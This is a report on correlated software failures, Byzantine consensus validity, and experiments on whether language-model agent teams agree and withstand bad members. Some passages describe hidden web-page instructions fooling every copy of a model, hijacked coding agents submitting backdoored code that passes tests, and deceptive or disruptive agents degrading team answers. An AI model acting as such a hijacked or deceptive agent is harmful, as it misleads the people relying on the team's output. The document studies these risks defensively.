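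In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

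Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a well-tested reference program. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
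| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence for these programs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification. Each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so the students can't simply have picked them up from the same teacher.

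### The dispute

Avizienis replied that N-version programming was a rigorous process, with rules to isolate the teams and a strict protocol for answering their questions. He said Knight and Leveson had measured only their own "casual programming process and their classroom programmers", and so had not tested N-version programming. He and his former students argued that a better process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had found very few identical faults.

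Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had followed Avizienis's published definition and isolated their programmers in the same way. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, although that experiment may have used unusually difficult inputs. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input due to different faults, and the voter receives only the results. The UCLA group had not tested whether its programs failed independently. A later NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of Avizienis's former students, did test this and also rejected independence.

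This settles the narrow question in Knight and Leveson's favour, but voting still helps, and they never claimed otherwise. On average, one of their programs failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. A designer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have expected the vote to fail on only about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

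### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write to a specification that would fail on input x. This measures how difficult x is. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on a given x is θ(x)². For an input chosen at random, the chance is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs:

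P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence predicts. The second, the variance, is positive unless every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. A random program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two random programs would both fail on one input in a million. They actually both fail on one in 10,000, because if the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the second has a 10% chance of failing too.

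Eckhardt and Lee calculated that, for one plausible but invented spread of difficulty, it would take 17 programs to get the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

Some inputs may be so hard that most programs fail on them, and then adding programs makes the vote less likely to be right. If 60% of programs fail on an input, one program chosen at random has a 40% chance of being right. A majority vote among three programs chosen the same way has a 35% chance, and a vote among 15 has a 21% chance.

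The model assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can choose them. If a hidden instruction in a web page fools every copy of an AI model, the attacker needs only one such page, however rare they are.

### Making the programs different on purpose

If programmers who use one method struggle with different inputs from those who use another, their programs should fail together less often. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Methods A and B, which might be different programming languages or ways of testing, each have their own difficulty function, and

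P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. In the example above, if A's hard 1% of inputs and B's hard 1% don't overlap, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify relying on this in a real system. In the data from the 27 programs, the covariance was positive. A designer also has to consider each method's reliability, because a method that is very different but much worse can make the pair less reliable. Littlewood and colleagues report that, for a two-out-of-three vote, one can even construct cases in which three equally reliable methods do worse than one method used three times.

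Separating the teams also has a drawback. Boeing decided against writing several versions of the software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch errors in the requirements, which would otherwise end up in every version.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Different companies train their models separately, much as N-version programming requires, but they may use similar data and methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the models' errors are. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

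On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from picking among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025 with a different measure, which also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

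Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, because two models that both give the correct answer then count as making the same mistake. The measure also leaves out how often models go wrong on the same questions, which matters just as much for f. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, there would almost certainly be no such questions, even if every model were wrong half of the time.

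More recent models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't select the correct answer when most of the models share a mistake.

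### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents. They combined 23 models with five agent systems, such as Claude Code and Codex, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. Programs written in different languages and by different agent systems shared failures, many of which came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

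Voting still helped on average, cutting failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must therefore have failed on about 416 inputs each on average, nearly all of the 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed together. This suggests that a large set of programs failed on the same inputs, and that voting didn't help any group with two members from that set.

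### What diversity buys

Using different models is the best-supported way to reduce shared failures in model-written programs, but it removes only some of them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs that twelve models wrote in five languages for 224 problems. Programs from different models differed more in behavior than programs from one model, but they still failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

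Changing only the prompt seems to do less. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, in which neither new prompts nor more random sampling fixed the lack of variety in a single model's output. So giving seven copies of a model different job titles is a weak reason to expect their errors to be independent.

Running a program again on slightly different data can help if the failure depends on the exact input. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that tried this with inputs on which one of the 27 programs had failed. For some faults, the program never failed on the altered inputs, while for others it failed 99% of the time. By analogy, rewording a question might help an agent that misunderstood the original phrasing, but not one that has learned a false fact.

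Giving agents different tools is like giving an aircraft different instruments to estimate its altitude. If one agent searches the web and another queries a company database, a single poisoned web page can't reach both directly. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that different sensors don't make the software that processes their readings fail independently. Similarly, two agents with different tools may still draw the same wrong conclusion if they run on the same model.

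A designer can at least stop one model from exceeding the limit by itself. In a team of seven with f = 2, no model should supply more than two agents, so the team needs at least four models. If every agent from one model fails, at least five others remain and can still reach agreement. This doesn't protect the team if two models share a weakness, and the measurements suggest that good models often do.

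Testing can show how often a particular team exceeds its limit, but only if this happens fairly often. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, a team would have to run about 4,600 realistic tasks without exceeding its limit to give 99% confidence that it does so on at most one task in 1,000. For one in 10,000, it would have to run about 46,000. Replacing one of the models means starting the tests again. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for the most demanding systems, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

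Agents can also share a mistake without breaking the protocol. If all seven misread the same sentence and start with the same wrong value, they can still exchange messages and count votes correctly. Validity then requires them to decide on the wrong value.

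## What counts as correct behaviour?

A protocol can work correctly and still produce a wrong decision, because its guarantees depend on a specification of which decisions are acceptable.

Lamport and colleagues did not define "a bad plan" because they found it hard to formalise. Instead, they relied on a robust way of combining opinions, such as a majority vote, because a few traitors can change the result of a vote between two options only if it is close.

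That reasoning is weaker when there are more options. *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten participants, three of them Byzantine. Of the seven honest participants, three vote for option 0, two for option 1, and one each for options 2 and 3. If all three Byzantine participants vote for option 1, it wins by five votes to three, although five of the seven honest participants voted for something else. Xu and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee a win for the honest participants' favourite unless that option leads the runner-up by more than f honest votes.

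### Five kinds of validity

Participants could satisfy agreement and termination by always retreating, whatever their opinions. Validity rules this out by limiting which decisions are acceptable. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) defines a validity condition as a function, val. Its input, c, lists the honest participants and what each proposed, and val(c) is the set of acceptable decisions. A protocol satisfies the condition if honest participants only ever decide on values in val(c).

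The table compares five conditions, assuming that participants can sign messages. In the third row, m is the number of possible values.

| What the condition requires | Participants needed, messages on time | Participants needed, messages late until an unknown time | A bad decision it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone is honest and proposes the same value, that value wins | f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Retreating when nine of ten generals are honest and favour attack |
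| If all honest participants propose the same value, that value wins | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | A temperature of 500 °C when honest thermometers read 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 |
| The value comes from an honest participant | mf + 1 | (m + 1)f + 1 | A plan that only one honest participant supports |
| The number lies within the range of honest inputs | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | A path between two safe paths that hits an obstacle |
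| The value passes an external test | f + 1 | 3f + 1 | A traitor's harmful proposal that passes the test |

The second condition is the form of validity used so far. It works well for yes-or-no decisions, because if the honest participants disagree, each answer has an honest supporter. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) points out that it fails for measurements such as temperature. Honest thermometers rarely give exactly the same reading, so the condition usually doesn't apply and the group may accept a traitor's value.

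### When every proposal is different

Requiring the group to choose a value that an honest participant proposed would solve the thermometer problem, but no protocol can guarantee this if every proposal may be different. Suppose five agents, one of which may be a traitor, each propose a different route. Whichever route the group chooses, the agent that proposed it may be the traitor. That agent may have invented its proposal and otherwise followed the protocol, so the other agents would see the same messages if it were honest, however many rounds of questions they asked.

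*Distributed Consensus Revisited* (Neiger, 1993) showed that the number of honest participants needed depends on the number of possible values. If five agents, at most one of them a traitor, choose among four routes, at least two must propose the same route. At least one of those two is honest, so the group can safely choose that route. In general, some value must have at least f + 1 supporters, where f is the number of traitors tolerated. This is guaranteed when n > mf, where n is the number of participants and m is the number of possible values. Tolerating three traitors with ten possible routes therefore takes 31 participants. If agents can propose any text, no team is large enough, because the number of possible values is unlimited.

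*All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* generalises this argument to other validity conditions when messages arrive on time. With signatures, the participants can all obtain the same list L of n proposals, in which every honest participant's entry is correct. Up to f entries may be false, and nobody knows which. The decision must therefore be acceptable whichever entries are false:

decision(L) ∈ ⋂ val(L′), for every list L′ made by removing up to f entries from L.

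The paper proves that participants with signatures can satisfy a non-trivial validity condition if and only if a computable rule always finds such a decision. Without signatures, they also need n > 3f. A condition is *trivial* if some fixed decision is always acceptable, so nobody needs to send messages.

Late messages make the problem harder, because participants may have to decide without hearing from f others, who may be honest. If one of the five agents is silent, the other four may propose four different routes, so the group needs a sixth agent. Civit and colleagues prove that, under partial synchrony, only trivial validity conditions are achievable when n is at most 3f, so designers can't tolerate that many traitors by choosing a weaker but still useful form of validity.

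A group can also allow itself to make no choice. Constantinescu and colleagues describe a condition under which the honest participants agree on either an honest participant's value or a special symbol meaning "no value". In the example with five different routes, they would agree on "no value", and somebody would still have to choose a route.

### Agreeing to hit an obstacle

When agents need to agree on a measurement, any value within the range of the honest agents' values is often good enough, and W-MSR, the filtering rule of LeBlanc and colleagues, guarantees one. Such a value can be dangerous when robots are choosing a way around an obstacle, because a compromise between going left and going right can lead them into it.

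Suppose four robots travelling in a convoy must all pass a metre-wide pillar on the same side. A value of −1 means passing one metre to the left of the pillar's centre, and +1 means passing one metre to the right. Two robots propose −1 and two propose +1. All four receive one another's values and run W-MSR with F = 1.

A robot at −1 hears one −1 and two +1s. It discards one +1 and averages the remaining values with its own:

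(−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3.

The robots at +1 move to +1/3 in the same way, so all four are now heading for the pillar. Each further step reduces their distance from its centre to a third of what it was, and after five steps in total they are within half a centimetre of 0. They will crash, even though every robot has followed the protocol and they agree on a value within the honest range.

If three robots had proposed −1, the group would have settled on −1 and passed safely. The rule causes trouble because it treats two alternatives as points on a scale and accepts anything between them. Constantinescu and colleagues make the same point about elections. If numbers stand for candidates, candidate 2 isn't a compromise between candidates 1 and 3.

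The robots could instead vote with −1 and +1 as the only possible decisions. This prevents them from agreeing on 0, but they could still choose a side that is blocked further along unless they check the path itself.

### Testing the decision

*Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) introduced a condition called *external validity*. The application supplies a test that every participant can run, and each participant submits its proposal with any evidence the test needs, such as the customer's digital signature for a payment. Honest participants may decide only on a value that passes. For the robots, the test could require a path to stay at least 0.6 metres from the pillar's centre, so −1 and +1 would pass and 0 would fail.

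Cachin and colleagues also give a randomised protocol that works with n > 3f even if message delays have no limit. Each participant sends its proposal to the others and waits for n − f proposals that pass the test. The group then votes on one participant at a time, deciding whether that participant has sent a valid proposal, and adopts the proposal of the first one it accepts. The group can adopt a traitor's proposal, but only if that proposal passes the test.

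Blockchains use external validity because their validators rarely propose identical blocks of transactions. If the honest validators' blocks differ, the second condition in the table would allow a traitor's block, even one containing a payment with an invalid signature. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* explains that external validity rules out invalid blocks, whoever proposed them.

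The guarantee covers only what the validity test checks. A malicious participant can propose a valid block that leaves out somebody's payment, and a hijacked coding agent can submit a program that passes every software test but contains a back door. All honest participants must also get the same result when they apply the validity test to the same proposal. If each asks a language model whether a plan is safe, some may accept a plan that others reject.

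### When correct answers don't match

A replicated service usually has no separate test for its results. In PBFT, for example, a client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas return it. According to Lamport and colleagues, majority voting of this kind assumes that all working processors produce the same output, which they will if they receive the same input. The same input guarantees the same output only if their programs are deterministic.

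Suppose four honest replicas of a bank receive a request to open an account, and each generates a random account number. The client needs two matching replies but gets four different numbers. The replicas' records now differ too, so a later payment to one of those numbers would succeed on one replica and fail on the other three. The bank can avoid this by having one replica choose the number and the group agree on it before any replica opens the account.

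Language models can cause the same problem even when they agree on the facts. Suppose seven agents, two of them Byzantine, answer a question about when a contract ends:

| Agents | Answers |
|---|---|
| Five honest agents | "31 March", "March 31st", "It ends on 31 March", "31/3", "The last day of March" |
| Two Byzantine agents | "30 June", "30 June" |

The five honest agents have given the same date, but no two of their answers are identical. If the software counts identical answers and takes the most common one, "30 June" wins with two votes. If it requires f + 1 matching answers, which is three here, it returns nothing.

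The designer can fix this by requiring a four-digit date, so that all five send "3103". Similar formats work for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but not for plans or essays. Another model could judge which answers mean the same thing, but it might match "10 to 12 days" with both "about 10 days" and "about 12 days" without matching those two with each other. The size of the largest group could then depend on which answer the software considered first. If each agent judges for itself, honest agents may count the same answers differently and reach different decisions.

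Running copies of one model with the same random seed can make their wording match if the software repeats every calculation exactly. But the copies would then also make the same mistakes.

### Faulty without a protocol

These conditions all refer to honest participants, which are those that follow their protocol, even if the result is bad. The four robots that agree to hit the pillar are all honest. If one of them had ignored W-MSR and stayed at −1, it would have been the only robot to miss the pillar, but it would have counted as faulty.

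An agent that has only a learned policy has no protocol to depart from. Software that detects faulty participants needs a description of what they should be doing. Correia, Veríssimo and Neves, in *Byzantine Consensus in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems*, report that detectors for Byzantine faults can't be completely independent of the algorithm they monitor, and that they catch only some faults. One detector they describe monitors an algorithm using a finite-state automaton, a simple model of the steps the algorithm can take. Without a protocol, a designer has no such steps to check an agent's behaviour against.

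Judging the agent by its results instead would be unreliable, because a cooperative agent may fail a hard task and a hijacked one may answer correctly until the attacker needs it to lie. When several agents contribute to a plan that fails, the failure doesn't show which of them was at fault.

The alternative is to compare the agent's behaviour with a stated norm. Some norms are easy to check, such as "pass on messages without changing them". Others leave room for judgement, such as Anand and Pappas's instruction to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. If those proposals are 10, 12, 13, 14 and 40, reviewers might disagree about whether an agent that answers 18, close to the average, has followed the instruction.

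Such disagreements affect the count of faulty agents. If one reviewer finds three faulty agents in a team of ten and another finds four, the team meets the requirement n > 3f by the first count but not by the second.

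## Do language-model agents reach agreement when asked to?

Groups of language models often fail to agree on a number, even when every member is cooperative and every message arrives on time. Stronger models tend to do better, and a few lines of ordinary code can bring even a very small model close to perfect agreement. The experiments closest to the classical problem used small models, crude attackers and only 10 to 30 runs per setting, so their failure rates are rough estimates.

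### Choosing a number together

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer give each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents exchange proposals and then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds if all the honest agents end with the same number and one of them started with it. No agent benefits from any particular number, so none has a reason to hold out for its own.

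Only 41.6% of 600 games without attackers succeeded. Agents running Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of their games, compared with 15.8% for agents running the 8-billion-parameter version. The success rate also fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most of the failed games ran out of time.

The agents would have succeeded every time by following a simple rule. They all received the same list of numbers in the first round, so each could have taken the median (or the lower of the two middle numbers) and voted to stop. Without attackers, that number is always one that an agent started with.

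The prompt also affected the results. In games without traitors, the larger model succeeded 75.4% of the time when it was told that all the agents were honest, but 59.1% of the time when it was warned of possible traitors.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents rarely stopped on a bad result, so the attackers mainly damaged liveness. The honest agents' prompt may have contributed to this. One rule required all agents to propose the same value to win, although the winning condition mentioned only the honest ones. An agent that took the first rule literally would wait for the attacker to agree.

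These attackers could not send different messages to different agents, because the simulator broadcast every message to everyone. The median rule would therefore still have made the honest agents agree after one round, on a number within their own range. It might not have met the study's stricter validity condition, since the median could be an attacker's number. No protocol can guarantee that condition here, because Neiger's bound requires 52 agents to tolerate one attacker when there are 51 possible values. But that limit doesn't explain most of the failures, which ended with no agreement at all.

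### Removing the extremes first

Anand and Pappas set an easier goal, requiring only that the honest agents hold the same number after the last round, no matter who had proposed it. But they used a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. In theory, a group with fifteen honest agents can tolerate up to seven attackers, but these agents often failed to agree with only two attackers, and sometimes with none.

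Anand and Pappas then added a filter like W-MSR's, which removes the f lowest and f highest proposals before the model sees them. The model still chooses its next number itself. Across 30 trials per setting, agents with the filter agreed nearly every time.

The table gives the results of two follow-up tests, with ten trials per entry. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. In the last row, the filter was set for six attackers, regardless of how many there were.

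| Test | Filter | No attackers | Two attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | None | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.3 | Correct f | – | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | None | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | Correct f | – | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.7 | None | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.7 | Correct f | – | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong estimate of f | None | 60% | 30% | 20% |
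| Wrong estimate of f | f = 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this game, then, a designer who knows only an upper limit on the number of attackers can still use the filter. Without the filter, agents facing six attackers failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Even when there are no attackers, the filter with f = 6 keeps only the middle two or three of fifteen proposals, so the models have little to disagree about.

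Ten trials are too few to estimate any single rate precisely. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and the unfiltered results for two attackers at the usual temperature vary from 10% to 70% across the paper's tables. Still, the filtered agents did better in every comparison in the table, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The filtered agents kept agreeing even with more than seven attackers, which can happen when the attacks are weak. The attackers' prompts told some of them to push the numbers up and others to push them down, and didn't mention the filter. Anand and Pappas warn that attackers who propose numbers within the honest agents' range could evade the filter. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a similar filter on three honest agents running a newer 9-billion-parameter model. The filter raised agreement from 24%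 to 37% against an attacker that proposed extreme values, but only from 14% to 23% against one trained to prevent agreement. With no attacker, agreement was 46%.

Anand and Pappas also tested a dense network with some links missing, which can in theory tolerate up to four attackers. With four or fewer attackers, the agents usually agreed without the filter, and adding it helped little.

### Cooperating only if everyone does

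El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, studied a game in which agents have to trust one another. Four agents each broadcast one word and then choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that hunts a hare gets 3, and an agent that hunts the stag gets nothing if anyone else hunts a hare. Each setting had 20 trials of five rounds. Without attackers, all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds.

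The attacker was a script that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted a hare. One such attacker makes group success impossible under the rules of the game, so the 0% success rate is not evidence about the models. The other agents hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, after they had seen the attacker's choice. Since the attacker never changes, hunting a hare is the better choice from then on. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched for good and averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama usually went back to the stag at least once and averaged 0.45.

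El Mir and colleagues also ran the game without attackers but limited whose words each agent could see. In the ring, each agent saw the words of its two neighbours. In the star, one central agent saw everything and the others saw only the central agent's word. The table shows how often all four hunted the stag:

| Visible words | Prompt described what agents could see | Prompt did not |
|---|---|---|
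| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The paper concludes that cooperation collapses because agents reason about what others may be hiding, and that the missing information itself does little harm. In the ring, four agents cooperated perfectly without seeing every word, which supports the second claim.

The first half is less certain because the prompts differed in other ways. The prompt that described the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompt left out the number of players, and the software also hid the past actions of players an agent couldn't see. In the first row of the table, every agent saw every word under both prompts, yet the results differ by 30 percentage points, so some of the effect probably comes from wording unrelated to hidden messages.

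### Larger groups and stronger models

Agents seem to agree much more easily when choosing between two options than among 51. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 agents to settle on 0 or 1 by messaging their neighbours. There were no attackers and either answer would do, so a rule that everyone always answers 0 would have worked at any size. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 99% or 100% of games. The weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 85%, and in almost none with 100 agents.

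De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, examined why size matters. Their agents hold one of two opinions, with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time sees everybody's current opinion and chooses again. Let m be the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. For most models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

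P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. A model with β = 1 then chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, and one with β = 4 about 83%. At β = 0 it picks at random.

A group of N agents reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above roughly (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a critical group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

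Agreement is harder when agents have conflicting incentives and can observe only their neighbours. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, asked 36 agents to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. If all agreed, half would earn £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half the reverse. Otherwise, none would earn anything. GPT-5.6 Sol agents agreed in 129 of 180 games. Agents using six older open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games on the same networks with the same communication rules.

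The open models did better when every message reached the whole network, a condition GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't tested under. Even then, a model's size didn't reliably predict whether its agents would agree. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 agreed in all 30 games in one such setting, while the 72-billion-parameter version never agreed and sent no messages.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results depended on the network:

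| Network | Messages to neighbours | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Small-world (clusters joined by shortcuts) | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Nine tight groups of four | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Agents that couldn't send messages still saw their neighbours' colours. GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed the majority of its neighbours, which works well until a tightly connected group settles on one colour. Each member then sees mostly its own colour and has little reason to change. W-MSR left the two groups of four at 0 and 10 for a similar reason. Messages help because agents can report what is happening outside their own group, and GPT-5.6 Sol did this more than the other models.

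The same model did much worse in a test from *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026). Agents estimated how many workers a company needed in each of three roles. Each agent held one private fact, and nobody asked them to agree. Gao counted them as agreeing if, after ten rounds, all their estimates for each role were within one worker of each other. Gao tested six GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models, with 40 runs per model in each setting.

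Four agents agreed in 223 of 240 runs when they shared explanations along with their numbers, but in only 21 when they shared numbers alone. In a harder version, six agents had facts that included one contract described twice and another that had been cancelled. They agreed in only 100 of 240 runs, even with explanations. Claude Sonnet 5.5's agents all reached the same accurate answer in 40 of 40 runs, compared with 5 of 40 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model's success at agreeing on a colour is therefore weak evidence that its agents will agree on a staffing plan.

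Agreement can also hide a mistake. In the harder version with numbers alone, the agents agreed in 38 runs and were wrong in 37 of them. De Marzo gives the same warning in *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, an AlphaGalileo notice about the published version of the group-size study.

Tasks that require everyone to submit the same correct answer are harder still. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents. The best of three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%. On problems where any agent might need data from any other, no team of 50 or more succeeded.

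### Moving at the same time

Cooperative agents can get in each other's way if they all act at once. For example, if two agents each adopt the other's number, they still disagree. *DPBench* (2026) measures how often agents deadlock when they compete for shared resources. When agents acted simultaneously, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs, although 20 runs of GPT-5.2 are too few to distinguish its rate from theirs. When agents took turns, GPT-5.2 never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of runs because its agents kept waiting.

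A shared convention would help, but agents that haven't communicated may each assume a different one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. She can signal to him with a light, which doesn't affect their shared score, or remove a wall so that he sees the animal, which lowers the score by 5 points. They gain 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrongly. Since they haven't agreed what the light means, the best plan is to remove the wall and take a guaranteed 5 points.

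In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and turned the light on to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean "dog". Each model's written reasoning described its own choice as the usual or natural one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, normally removed the wall. More capable models didn't reliably do better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Agents did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on whichever animal it saw. When Hayler and colleagues instead gave both players the same written principles for coordinating with strangers, the agents consistently took the safe 5 points.

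Unlike general principles, a protocol fixes each step in advance, and a model can help write one. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes coding agents that use GPT-6.1 Sol to discover new consensus protocols. Once such a protocol runs as ordinary code, the models no longer need to agree by conversation.

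## How do bad members affect the answers of language-model teams?

One bad member can make a language-model team lose from a few points of accuracy to more than half of its correct answers. The loss depends on how convincing the member is, its position in the team and whether the others can check what it tells them. Several defences work well against crude attackers, but even the best rely on agents' ability to recognise a wrong answer.

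### One faulty agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran some of the first broad tests, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing team designs, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The teams wrote code, solved trick maths problems, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better, with each task scored out of 100.

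| Team structure | How the agents work | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Some agents discuss or compete, and one above them judges | 5.5 |
| Flat | Agents discuss the task as equals | 10.5 |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer before choosing. But the faulty agents also had different jobs. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the only coder, while in one of the hierarchical teams, a second debater did the same job as the faulty one. That redundancy may have helped as much as the agent at the top did.

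The loss also depended on the task. Teams lost 22.6 points on code, where one wrong line can break a program, but only 4.7 on translation. In the two most vulnerable teams, telling every agent to challenge what it received and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the loss, though this remedy assumes the inspector is honest.

A final agent that combines the other members' answers doesn't protect a team much against a bad member if it has no other source of information. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a *mixture of agents*, in which three agents answer a question, three more write new answers after reading the first three, and a final agent combines the results. On a test of general questions, a team with Llama 3.1 70B as its final agent beat a reference model 49.2% of the time. With one deceptive member, its win rate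 fell to 37.9%, about the same as that of the final model working alone.

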